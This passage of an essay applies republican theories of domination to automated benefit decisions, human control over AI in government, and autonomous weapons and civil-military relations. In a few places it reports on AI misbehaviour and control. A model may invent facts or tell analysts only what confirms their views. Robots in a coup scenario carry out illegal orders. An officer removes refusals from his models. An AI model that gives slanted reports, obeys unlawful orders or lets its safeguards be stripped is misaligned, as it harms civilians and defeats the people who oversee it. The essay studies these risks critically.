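The system cannot dominate anyone on Pettit's definition, because only an agent with intentions can. A storm, for example, can ruin a farmer without dominating him. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for automated systems, which in their view have neither wills nor intentions. Newer systems make that view easier to question. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, adapt and pursue goals over a series of actions. One can dispute whether pursuing a goal that someone else has set amounts to having a will, but a program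 that only scores benefit claims does not pursue goals.

Some republicans reject the definition. Dorothea Gädeke, whose work Sparks and Jayaram discuss, gives the example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower men and women alike, but Gädeke holds that only the women are dominated, because society would effectively punish an attack on a man. On this view, domination lies in unequal standing, and a system of rules can create it without anyone's ill will. An agency that scores every benefit claimant for fraud, but nobody who claims tax relief on a pension, arguably creates such domination even if all its scores are accurate.

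The operator is a more obvious candidate, because its managers can change the data a system uses, when it acts and the order of its steps, as HMRC's staff did when they moved the payroll check. The owner has similar power over every agency that uses its product.

Hamilton is mainly concerned with owners, although he writes about advertising and social media rather than government. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements will spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour much as the slave does. The example is weak, since nobody at the advertising company is trying to control him. A better one is OpenAI's decision to cut off a man who had used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor. The decision may have been sensible, but voters and courts had no part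 in it.

Hamilton disputes the usual reply that people can stop using a product they dislike. Hamilton argues that avoiding the largest technology firms would mean almost giving up the internet, and that people who did so would still live under politicians and laws that other users had helped to choose. The reply is even weaker for a benefits claimant, who never chose the product and cannot opt out.

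Hamilton concedes that newspapers and television networks have long posed a similar threat. If domination is this common, an instance of it is not necessarily urgent. It is serious only when the power is large, its use has few limits, and people cannot escape it.

### An agency that licenses its model

A hypothetical agency meets that description. It licenses a model from a firm to score each claimant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to have stopped qualifying, and it automatically ends payments to anyone who scores 90 or above. A statute defines who qualifies, but the agency's managers chose the threshold of 90. The firm trains and updates the model and keeps its workings secret. So far, every family that has lost its payments was in fact ineligible.

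Power over these claims has passed from the caseworkers who used to decide them to the managers. The statute defines who is entitled but doesn't mention scores, so the managers could lower the cut-off to 80 whenever they liked, and eligible families might then lose their payments. Citizens share control of that choice only through a minister and a parliament, who may not know that the cut-off exists. If a claimant appealed and proved that she qualifies, the tribunal would restore her payments but leave the cut-off at 80 for everyone else.

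The firm could release a new version that treats irregular earnings as more suspicious. The wish to keep the agency's business might restrain it, but only from changes the agency was likely to notice. Citizens have no control over the firm except through the agency, which has to know what to ask for. Engin and colleagues argue that if an agency cannot specify what it must be able to inspect, or cannot judge a supplier's claims, it has lost the ability to govern a system before it starts using it. A claimant also cannot contest anything with the firm, which will say that the agency made the decision. If she complains to the agency, it will tell her that the score came from the model.

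So the arrangement fails the test even while its record is perfect. To pass, the agency would have to publish the cut-off and get the minister's approval to change it. Its contract would have to fix the version of the model, let the agency test any update before using it, and give auditors access. Payments would have to continue until an appeal was over, and a tribunal that found a fault in the system would need the power to order the agency to reopen similar cases. None of this would make the model more accurate, so someone who cares only about accuracy would see it as wasted money.

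The problem is harder if the agency uses a general language model, because the firm will have trained it to follow principles that apply far beyond benefits. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a written "constitution". *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) objects that a company which writes such a document alone is asking everyone else to trust it with political choices. Abiri proposes that citizens draft one through public hearings and assemblies, that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train every leading model in the country on it, and that special AI courts be set up. This would give people a share of control. But Abiri accepts that public principles do not reveal how a model reached a particular decision, which a claimant needs to know to contest it. He also assumes that training a model on written principles works as its developers say.

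### The argument for letting machines apply the rules

Sparks and Jayaram use the same theory to argue for automation. Republicans have always wanted a government of laws, not of men, but somebody must decide which law fits a case and what it requires, which gives them power over the person concerned.

Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest the decision and have abuses punished, if the official is trustworthy by local standards, if citizens have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and if those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think this is too generous. In their example, the law lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". They argue that even if the law meets all of Pettit's conditions, anyone the officer stops is still subject to the officer's will, because the phrase is vague and courts will often defer to the officer.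 Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has been searched this way would agree.

An automated system has no will, mood or wish for deference. It also treats like cases alike, so people can learn the rules and plan around them. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that a well-designed system could be the ideal public servant. They add that a machine cannot be anyone's social superior, borrowing from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees the same advantage in inherited laws because the people who made them are dead.

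This is a strong argument against a capricious caseworker. The obvious objection is that the machine carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that designers at least have to settle their criteria in advance, without knowing whom they will affect. They cite the republican Frank Lovett, who argues that even the subjects of an unaccountable ruler gain something when he binds himself to public rules, because they know what to expect. Sparks and Jayaram add that automation protects people properly only if their representatives put the system in place, if it uses factors everyone can accept, and if people can contest its decisions. They say that a bank's loan algorithm would fail these conditions and just carry out the bankers' will.

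Because of those conditions, Hamilton regards the two articles as complementary. He is mostly right, since his article is about the danger from owners and the other is about the danger from officials. In the invented agency, automation took power from hundreds of caseworkers and gave some of it to a few managers and a firm. Whether claimants became freer depends on how well the law controls the managers and the firm.

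The two sides disagree about automated systems that the law does not control. Sparks and Jayaram, following Lovett, would still count automation as some improvement, because the rules stay the same from case to case. For Hamilton, the unaccountable power is itself the injury. Sparks and Jayaram have the stronger argument if the rules are public and stay fixed. But a supplier can retrain a model every month, and nobody outside the company may be able to state the rule it follows. When a model is secret and changes often, claimants lose the predictability that was supposed to compensate them. They also face a power that reaches every case at once, whereas a cruel caseworker affects only the cases they handle.

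The two articles also differ on whether algorithms themselves can dominate people. Hamilton often writes as if they do, while Sparks and Jayaram deny that this is possible. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because every remedy Hamilton proposes would also give people more power over the algorithms' makers.

Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own case. They suspect that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. Some writers explain this unease by the fact that a judge, unlike a machine, could have been the defendant, but that is barely true of many real judges. Sparks and Jayaram's own explanation is that a person can blame or resent a human official, who will feel it. A caste system denies this to the lower castes, who may not reproach those above them. People can criticise a machine but cannot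 sensibly resent it, and its designer can often say that nobody could have foreseen the result. They are not sure how much this matters, and they remark that society is not like a marriage.

Susienka argues more firmly, in *Philosophy of AI*, that a person sentenced to life in prison or refused cover for a life-saving treatment deserves to have someone bear the moral weight of that decision, even if an AI would have been accurate and unbiased. This is a claim about respect rather than freedom, and it would apply even if the person had full control over the machine.

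### Decisions reserved for people

In *The Non-Delegable Core*, Zeynep Engin and David Hand (2025) argue that some functions of government must stay under human authority, however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. They also describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully oversee it.

The 2026 paper by Engin and colleagues says which decisions belong to the core:

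- those that determine fundamental rights;
- those that use coercive power;
- those with irreversible consequences;
- those that need moral judgement in context, which nobody can fully specify in advance.

It counts individual decisions on welfare, bail and child protection among them. A person must be present "in the act of deciding" each one, so supervising from a distance or reviewing results afterwards is not enough. Many existing safeguards would not meet this standard. Santoro (2026), in *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, points out that the human "in the loop" often appears only at the end, after others have set the objectives and constraints that shaped the output.

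The argument depends on the difference between being answerable and being accountable. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and opening it to inspection. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues take no position on what machines lack, so improvements in machines cannot refute their argument.

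They appeal twice to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They cite *The Concept of Law* (1961) for the claim that authorisation is structurally a relationship between human beings, so a chain of authority that ends in an algorithm has no one at its end. This is the less convincing of the two appeals, because Hart held that law rests on rules that officials accept in practice, and officials could accept a rule that gives legal force to a machine's output. A separate argument would be needed to show that they should not.

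Engin and colleagues also cite Hart to argue that when a machine settles a case its rules leave open, the people who wrote those rules have not decided it. This is their answer to the most natural objection, that the people who wrote the rules have already decided every case under them. Hart showed that rules always leave some cases open. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but somebody must decide whether it covers a child's electric toy car, which the people who passed the ban may never have thought about. Sparks and Jayaram also observe that laws do not apply themselves, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Sparks and Jayaram think officials dominate people when filling gaps in the rules, so they want a machine to fill those gaps instead.

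On the hard cases, Engin and colleagues have the better argument, because an official who must give reasons can at least be challenged on them. But their reply does not apply to everything on their list. A camera that fines drivers for passing a red light uses coercive power, but the rule leaves almost nothing to judge, so it is reasonable to say that the legislature made the decision and the camera only recorded the facts. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field for others to work out. A sensible boundary would reserve a decision for people when the rule does not settle the case or when a mistake cannot be undone. An appeal can restore a benefit, but it cannot always restore a lost home, and it cannot reverse a death.

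Engin and colleagues consider two other objections. One is that a second AI could check the first. They answer that this lengthens the chain without adding anyone who is responsible. Sparks and Jayaram, however, would allow appeals to another automated system, and suggest that this might be better than restoring human discretion. A second system may well catch errors, so the disagreement is only about whether appeals can end there. The other objection is that a good algorithm is more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues accept this, but reply that it improves what the system does without settling who answers for it.

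A critic can press the second point further. In the traditional model that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister answered to parliament for thousands of decisions made by other people. If she could be accountable for a distant clerk's decision, it is not obvious why she can't be accountable for a machine's. Engin and colleagues can reply that the clerk was also responsible, and that nobody replaces the clerk when a machine decides. That is true, but it supports having more than one responsible person, not necessarily having one present at every decision. Requiring someone to be present is the weakest part of the theory and, for an agency with millions of claims, the most expensive.

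They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as evidence that the pressure to delegate is real. Officials gradually removed human review of automated debt notices, and hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful. This is good evidence that governments will drop human review, but poor evidence for the paradox, because Robodebt relied on a crude income calculation, not a system too capable to question.

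Pettit's test could easily miss cumulative effects. A welfare system may make decisions that are each open to appeal and still disadvantage one group across millions of cases, a pattern no claimant can see in her own file. In their 2026 paper, Engin and colleagues therefore extend the core to cover these effects and require an institution that monitors all the decisions and has the power to correct them. An appeals tribunal cannot do this because it hears only from people who appeal.

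### When the governed cannot follow the governor

All of these remedies depend on people understanding enough to use them. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds, and have left this unstated because it has always been true. He imagines an AI that far exceeds any human institution, with a limited constitutional role and legal provisions for overriding it.

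He distinguishes opacity, which disclosure or better tools could cure, from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even with full access. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, was opaque because its maker kept its workings a trade secret, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in 2016. If the reasoning behind a policy were incomprehensible, citizens could never judge whether they could accept the reasons for it, so Pettit's requirement could not be applied.

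Central banks publish their minutes, their governors testify to legislators, and politicians can replace the governors. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. But each check depends on someone outside the bank being able to judge its performance. Rost argues that all three fail together if the institution is far more capable than its overseers. Republicans can reform an ordinary institution that dominates people by changing its mandate or staff, but there is nothing comparable to change when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

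One might object that this result was inevitable, since Rost applies standards that require understanding to a being defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that his standards give mixed results for existing institutions: central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the standards are not biased against every powerful institution, but in his main case the conclusion still follows closely from the definition. The more useful claim is that if the gap between a system and its overseers grows, checks that used to fail separately will start to fail at the same time.

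The gap also varies by task, since an address is far easier to check than a tax policy. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and having several systems check each other.

### Elected masters and the cost of contesting them

Elected officials, whom the argument has so far treated as the remedy for domination, can also be its source. The lawyer Jamie Susskind proposes that algorithms meet the moral standards a community sets democratically. Hamilton objects that those standards may themselves violate some members' liberty. For Pettit, democracy is valuable because it protects people from domination, so winning an election does not justify a majority in using a scoring system to harass a minority.

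Executives are a more immediate danger, because they command the agencies. Rost recalls the Roman dictators, who held full emergency powers for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Modern emergency powers have tended to last longer and spread further. A government with an obedient AI system has less need to persuade its own staff, some of whom might have refused. Sparks and Jayaram count the loss of officials' discretion as a gain for freedom, but under a bad government that discretion may be people's last protection.

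Hamilton's examples from abroad show that it helps little to ask only whether a state or a company is in charge. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, and Elon Musk's X complied with Turkish demands to censor posts before an election. In both cases the company had a power that the people affected could not control, and those people would have been better off if the company had refused the government. A supplier's private veto over military or police uses is also beyond the control of the people it affects. It may protect them from a dominating state, but the supplier can give it up whenever it likes, so a republican would prefer the protection to come from a court.

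Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would spread the power to refuse more widely. They draw on Protestant political thought of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which treated public power as the product of a covenant among communities. On their view, tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies should be able to reject an algorithmic system within their domains. Individuals could resist a system that intruded on their conscience before it caused actual harm, since "a credible threat of interference is enough". This is close to Pettit's point about the master. But every refusal also affects other people. A tenant council that rejects a system for allocating repairs may leave some tenants dependent on a council that favours others.

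Contesting a decision also takes time, money and confidence, which people who depend on benefits often lack. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 families, 400 of them appeal, and all 400 win. Every appeal was decided correctly, but the other 600 families still go without the payments they are owed. Free advice, simpler forms and continued payments during appeals would help, but they cost money, and some of the payments will go to people who were never entitled to them. A republican has to accept these costs or explain how much domination is tolerable, which republican theory does not specify.

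In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes a more basic objection to the demand that more people take a greater part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds because it answers no real need for legitimation. Meeting it would duplicate existing structures of government and use up resources in a way that itself leads to injustice. He also considers the demand morally short-sighted, which creates oversights and new problems, and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that inspire it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

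These objections apply to holding citizens' assemblies for every algorithm, and to some extent to Abiri's plan. They apply much less to Pettit, who does not ask citizens to deliberate about each decision. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also defend democratisation against eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks.

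The Child Benefit case gives some support to both sides. Parliament, auditors and an appeals process already existed, as Himmelreich would point out, but none of them had to approve the decision to move the payroll check. Requiring a named senior official to approve it would have added very little work.

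## Arguments about who may decide to use force

If people should keep the decisions that nobody can undo, they should keep decisions to kill. But a state at war makes several kinds of decision about force: a government decides to fight, an officer approves a target, and a person or machine releases the weapon. A machine could take over one kind while people keep the rest.

### Going to war, approving a target, releasing a weapon

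Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect the decision to go to war. Leaders might rely on software that predicts what an enemy will do. A state might also let an automated defence respond on its own to an attack, and the response might start a war. In one of their scenarios, an underwater drone fails to recognise a warning shot as a warning. Governments count on each other's commanders to understand such signals in a crisis.

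A state could also lose the ability to explain why it used force. Britain held an inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003, but a similar inquiry would be of no use if the reason were an AI output that nobody had understood. Even if the AI's prediction were correct, leaders would still have to decide how much danger their country should accept to avoid a war. Democratic authority has its strongest claim here because this is a question about ends. Several nuclear powers have already said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller also report a more hopeful argument, that software could help tired leaders compare their options, which supports using AI as an adviser but not letting it decide.

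Approving a target involves both facts and values. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine may identify a building better than an officer can, but someone still has to decide how many bystanders' deaths a destroyed missile launcher is worth. If this were left to the machine, whoever configured it would be making that decision. An officer can also stop making the decision without noticing. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes research on a cockpit system that turns radar data into moving icons marked friend or foe. The software in such a system largely chooses the target, even though the pilot fires.

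By the time someone releases a weapon, there is often little left to judge. A torpedo can find its own way to a ship that an officer chose, and Sparrow thinks such weapons raise no new moral problem. Human approval at release mainly provides a last chance to stop, for example if the enemy surrenders. A navy gives up little control by letting an interceptor shoot down an incoming missile without approval. By contrast, the US Air Force's LOCAAS project was for a missile that would search 33 square miles and pick its own targets. Whoever releases such a weapon does not know what it will hit, and most arguments about "killer robots" concern these weapons.

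### Speed, rivals and frightened soldiers

Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he states the military case for them well. Pilots in air combat have less and less time to dodge or fire, and may soon have less than a person needs to decide. An enemy can also jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, every other country will have a powerful reason to build them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also expects adversaries to use more autonomy, and thinks people will have to trust machines they can no longer supervise effectively.

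Speed also endangers both sides. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the risk of a "flash war" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In such a war, machines would react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to stop the fighting from escalating. A country that gave up autonomous weapons alone would still face this danger, and might also lose the war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore suggests that each country insist on human control of its adversaries' weapons. A country could do this without trusting the other side's officers, as long as it thought them less dangerous than a machine without compassion. Human control is difficult to verify, however, because an inspector might confirm that a missile waits for approval today, but not that it will still do so after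 the next software update.

There is also a moral case for delegation. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It would feel no fear or anger, could combine information from more sensors than a person can, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin also thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. That tendency may have contributed to the US Navy shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

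Arkin cites a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on US troops in Iraq, in which about 10% said they had mistreated civilians and 17% agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. The report also found that 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. But the mistreatment consisted of hitting or kicking people and needlessly damaging property, which an autonomous missile would not prevent. Bad behaviour by people also does not show that machines would do better. Arkin lists problems he had yet to solve, including how to turn the law into code and how to tell fighters from civilians. AI recognises objects far better now than when he wrote, but recognising a rifle is not enough to tell whether the farmer carrying it is a fighter.

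His best reply is that machines need only do better than soldiers, not be perfect. If realistic trials showed that a machine killed fewer civilians, an army that refused to use it would be accepting more civilian deaths. Anyone who still objected would need a reason that did not depend on error rates.

### A war crime with nobody to try

Sparrow offers such a reason. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here:

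- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict what it will do, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame her.
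- The machine cannot suffer in a way that would make punishment meaningful.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who makes real choices that his commander does not control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Using these weapons therefore wrongs the victims if nobody answers for their deaths, or the officer if she answers for a choice she did not make, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

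Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, grants in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that an army can retrain or punish a person who fails, while an AI agent has no career to end and no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander who fielded the agent must answer for what it does.

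Sparrow would respond that this punishes officers for things they could not control. That is less unfair than it sounds if the officer chose to deploy the weapon and knew the risk. But she would then be guilty of recklessness, which is a different wrong from deciding to bomb men who had surrendered. Nobody would answer for the choice to kill those men, even though the officer would answer for deploying the weapon, so Nichols narrows the gap without closing it. Oimann and Tollon (2024) add that researchers on this subject often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is.

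### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's concern with trials rests partly on an argument about dignity. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Without this, he argues, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He makes a similar complaint about anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides whom they kill.

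If this demand requires only that someone answer for each death, a commander who accepts responsibility as Nichols proposes might satisfy it. If it requires that someone consider the particular person before killing him, a lot of ordinary warfare violates it, since a gunner shelling a trench knows nothing about the men in it. A defender of dignity can accept that conclusion, as Sparrow does for mines.

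Arkin's argument is harder to answer. Suppose soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians and a machine would kill three. Anyone who rejects the machine on grounds of dignity has to explain to the seven it would have spared why the manner of killing matters more than their lives. The dignity argument is therefore a weak case for banning a machine that actually saves lives, but a more convincing reason to require a named person to take responsibility whenever a machine kills.

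### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, so they can sometimes stop a crime that their commanders want. People can also distrust a machine, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* credits human control with averting nuclear war and asks whether military AI could permit this type of disobedience.

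The White House memorandum *NSPM-11* (June 2026) called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols comments that "respect requires discretion", meaning the ability to break a rule as well as follow it. Software can already refuse in a sense, because companies train their models to decline some requests. But Nichols alters the models he runs at home to remove refusals that get in the way. He suggests military engineers do the same, provided officials test each altered model before a unit uses it. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten a great many people, but a few engineers might be enough to make software do it.

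Defenders of delegation can cite Arkin's survey, since troops who would not report a comrade's crime might also obey an order to commit one. A machine trained to obey the law might refuse every time. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends rules requiring machines to obey the law but also describes how such rules could fail. In one scenario, an army in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Machines that reliably refused such orders would be a better safeguard than people who might not, but only if the officials they should restrain could not disable the refusal.

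### The civilians' right to be wrong

Refusing orders needs limits too, because officers who disobeyed every order they thought foolish would in effect be governing the country. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control. Under it, civilians make policy and leave professional officers to run military affairs, and in return officers stay out of politics. FPRI's *What military officers need to know about civil military relations* (2013) quotes Huntington's view that such officers will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority".

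Peter Feaver, another political scientist, doubts that this bargain explains much. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, he found that American civilians regularly intruded into military matters during the Cold War and that the officer corps became more political, yet the United States prevailed. Feaver treats civilians as a principal and the military as their agent, like a client and a builder, and asks how civilians can make sure the military is working rather than shirking. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) describes the aim as a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. In *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, Feaver (2015) adds that new technology keeps blurring the line between military and civilian expertise, and that civilian leaders decide in each case where to draw it.

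Feaver's best-known principle is that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Liang, in *Celebrating the Civilian’s Right to be Wrong on Military Matters*, explains that officers are experts in security, but elected officials have to weigh security against other goods and may take risks with it. If they judge badly, voters can punish them. Civilians hold this right against their military advisers, so it does not excuse unlawful orders. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but says that thirty years of American experience show how much it strains military professionalism.

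On this principle, a machine that predicted attacks better than the president would still have no right to order a war. But Liang's worry about generals applies to machines too. Overriding military advice is politically risky because no administration wants to look careless about national security. A president who ignored a computer's warning and then suffered an attack would be in even more trouble, so a cautious president might do whatever the computer recommended.

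### Software as an obedient agent

Software can fail the civilians in Feaver's account even though it has no career to protect or rival policy to promote, and so no reason to shirk. CNAS warns that a model might invent facts or give analysts only the information that confirms what they already believe. A good officer, by contrast, tells civilians what they don't want to hear. Civilians also cannot deter software by threatening to dismiss it. And as Nichols observes, a thousand agents may run on the same flawed model, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others.

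Nichols also writes that an agent running on a company's servers answers both to the military unit and to the vendor, "but only one can be the commander". Huntington's bargain was with a profession that exists to serve the state, while a technology firm also has shareholders and other customers. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments cannot have both the full benefit of private expertise and full control over it. They find that US policy on autonomous weapons moved from joint development to light regulation, then to building expertise inside the state, and finally to strict rules. In their account, governments keep changing course because every arrangement gives up some competence or some control.

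Nichols proposes that military units control the models themselves, including the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. This would strengthen military command by ending the vendor's power over the unit, but it would also let the military remove the model's refusals, which are one of the few checks on that command.

### An army that needs fewer people

Human armies also restrain rulers more generally. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot do too much harm to the population that supplies its soldiers and police, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. Forethought adds that a leader might not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from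 intervening.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI much more advanced than existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. One can also object that soldiers are unreliable guardians of democracy, since most coups have needed their help. Part of Feaver's problem was always how to protect civilians from the army. Automation could make a coup by generals harder but one by a head of state easier. A coup by the head of state is probably the greater concern in the United States because, as Feaver notes, the country has not seen a significant coup attempt since 1783.

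A republican cares about what a ruler could do, even if the present ruler would never do it. The need for willing soldiers limits what a ruler could do, even when no soldier has to refuse. Forethought proposes replacing this limit with rules that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments must buy such systems from several suppliers. Dividing control would be a military disadvantage, because forces under separate control are harder to coordinate in a war.

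### What meaningful human control requires

Many critics of autonomous weapons want people to keep "meaningful human control", which means control by people who have the information, time and power to change what a weapon or system does. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that simply putting a person in front of a machine does not remove the risk. For an officer approving a target, the three conditions are roughly these:

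- **Information:** she knows what the target is, how old and reliable the evidence is, and which civilians may be nearby.
- **Time:** she can check that evidence before the weapon acts.
- **Power:** she can reject or change the attack without damaging her career, and can call it off if circumstances change.

An officer's decision to use force determines what happens only if the weapon also meets certain conditions. According to a summary by the US senator Gallego (2026), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area and allow someone to terminate their use. A weapon could meet all of these conditions while an officer approved its targets without reading about them, so the officer must meet conditions too.

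The time available to check each target depends partly on staffing. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking a thousand targets a day would then take 333 hours of work, or about 42 officers on eight-hour shifts. With only five officers, an army could check 120 targets a day and would have to skip the rest or strike them unchecked.

When a weapon must fire within seconds, people have to control it in advance. A ship's captain cannot approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles, but can decide when to switch the defences on and off and what they may fire at. This works best over a small area and a short time, because a town street approved as a target at noon may be full of children by one o'clock. Leaders deciding whether to go to war usually have longer, so their main difficulty is getting information, particularly about why software predicts an attack.

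### A sword for democracy

Some supporters of military AI say it protects democracy. David Ulevitch, who invests in military start-ups, has said that "democracy demands a sword". Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* objects to three assumptions behind this argument: that AI will be decisive in a war between major powers, that it will make war more humane, and that democracies can easily manage the threat it poses to them.

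Later events have weakened the objection to the first assumption more than the other objections. The essay describes machine learning as not yet widely adopted for fighting, but the United States has since used AI heavily against Iran. However, Iran is not a rival of equal strength, so the campaign does not show that AI would decide a war with China. The essay also suggests that the best defence against an enemy's AI may be to destroy its communications, but as Sparrow saw, this gives armies a reason to build weapons that work without them.

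The essay is more persuasive on the second assumption. It argues that a system predictable enough to govern will be less powerful than one that uses tactics no human could conceive, and that a system that must consult a person cannot act at machine speed. Supporters of delegation therefore cannot count on getting both the full restraint Arkin describes and the full speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

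The third objection is that public debate and careful testing are slow, and a democracy that gives them up to keep pace with an authoritarian rival loses part of what it set out to defend. The essay also warns that governments may turn military AI to surveillance, and criticises them for telling the public little about how they use it in war.

Scott Rutter, a retired US Army officer who commanded troops in Iraq, makes a strong case for the opposing view in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He argues that if American companies refuse military work, it will go to foreign developers or to domestic competitors with weaker commitments. China, he says, is investing in the same capabilities without equivalent ethical constraints. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's refusal would stop autonomous weapons. Taken alone, however, the argument would justify copying anything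 a rival did.

Rutter's position is more limited. He objects to leaving the rules of war to contracts between procurement officials and companies, and wants a standing panel drawn from industry, the military, government and civil society. The panel would set binding standards, including the minimum human control required before an AI system can authorise lethal force. He wants these limits written into statutes and treaties, which would let legislators reject or amend the panel's proposals.

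## What governments have written into law and policy

Rutter wants legislators to put limits on military AI into statutes and treaties. So far, they have written many more rules for AI that decides about benefits and loans than for AI that helps choose targets. In the United States, most of the rules on weapons are policies that the president or the defence secretary can change alone.

One can compare these rules by asking who must make a decision, who may override it, whether the person it affects can appeal, and who can rewrite the rule. If an official can rewrite it at will, a family it protects is like a slave with a kind master, because even under a good rule their protection depends on the official's goodwill.

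### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them just as significantly. Stopping a benefit is such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it.

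Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to governments. It allows a parliament to let an agency automate its decisions as long as the law also protects the people concerned. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let its customer obtain "human intervention", give her side and contest the outcome. Article 22 does not itself guarantee these rights to someone whose benefit a program has stopped under a statute, so she depends on what the statute provides.

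An agency might try to avoid the article by having a clerk sign off on every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German company whose credit scores banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked at who held real authority rather than formal authority.

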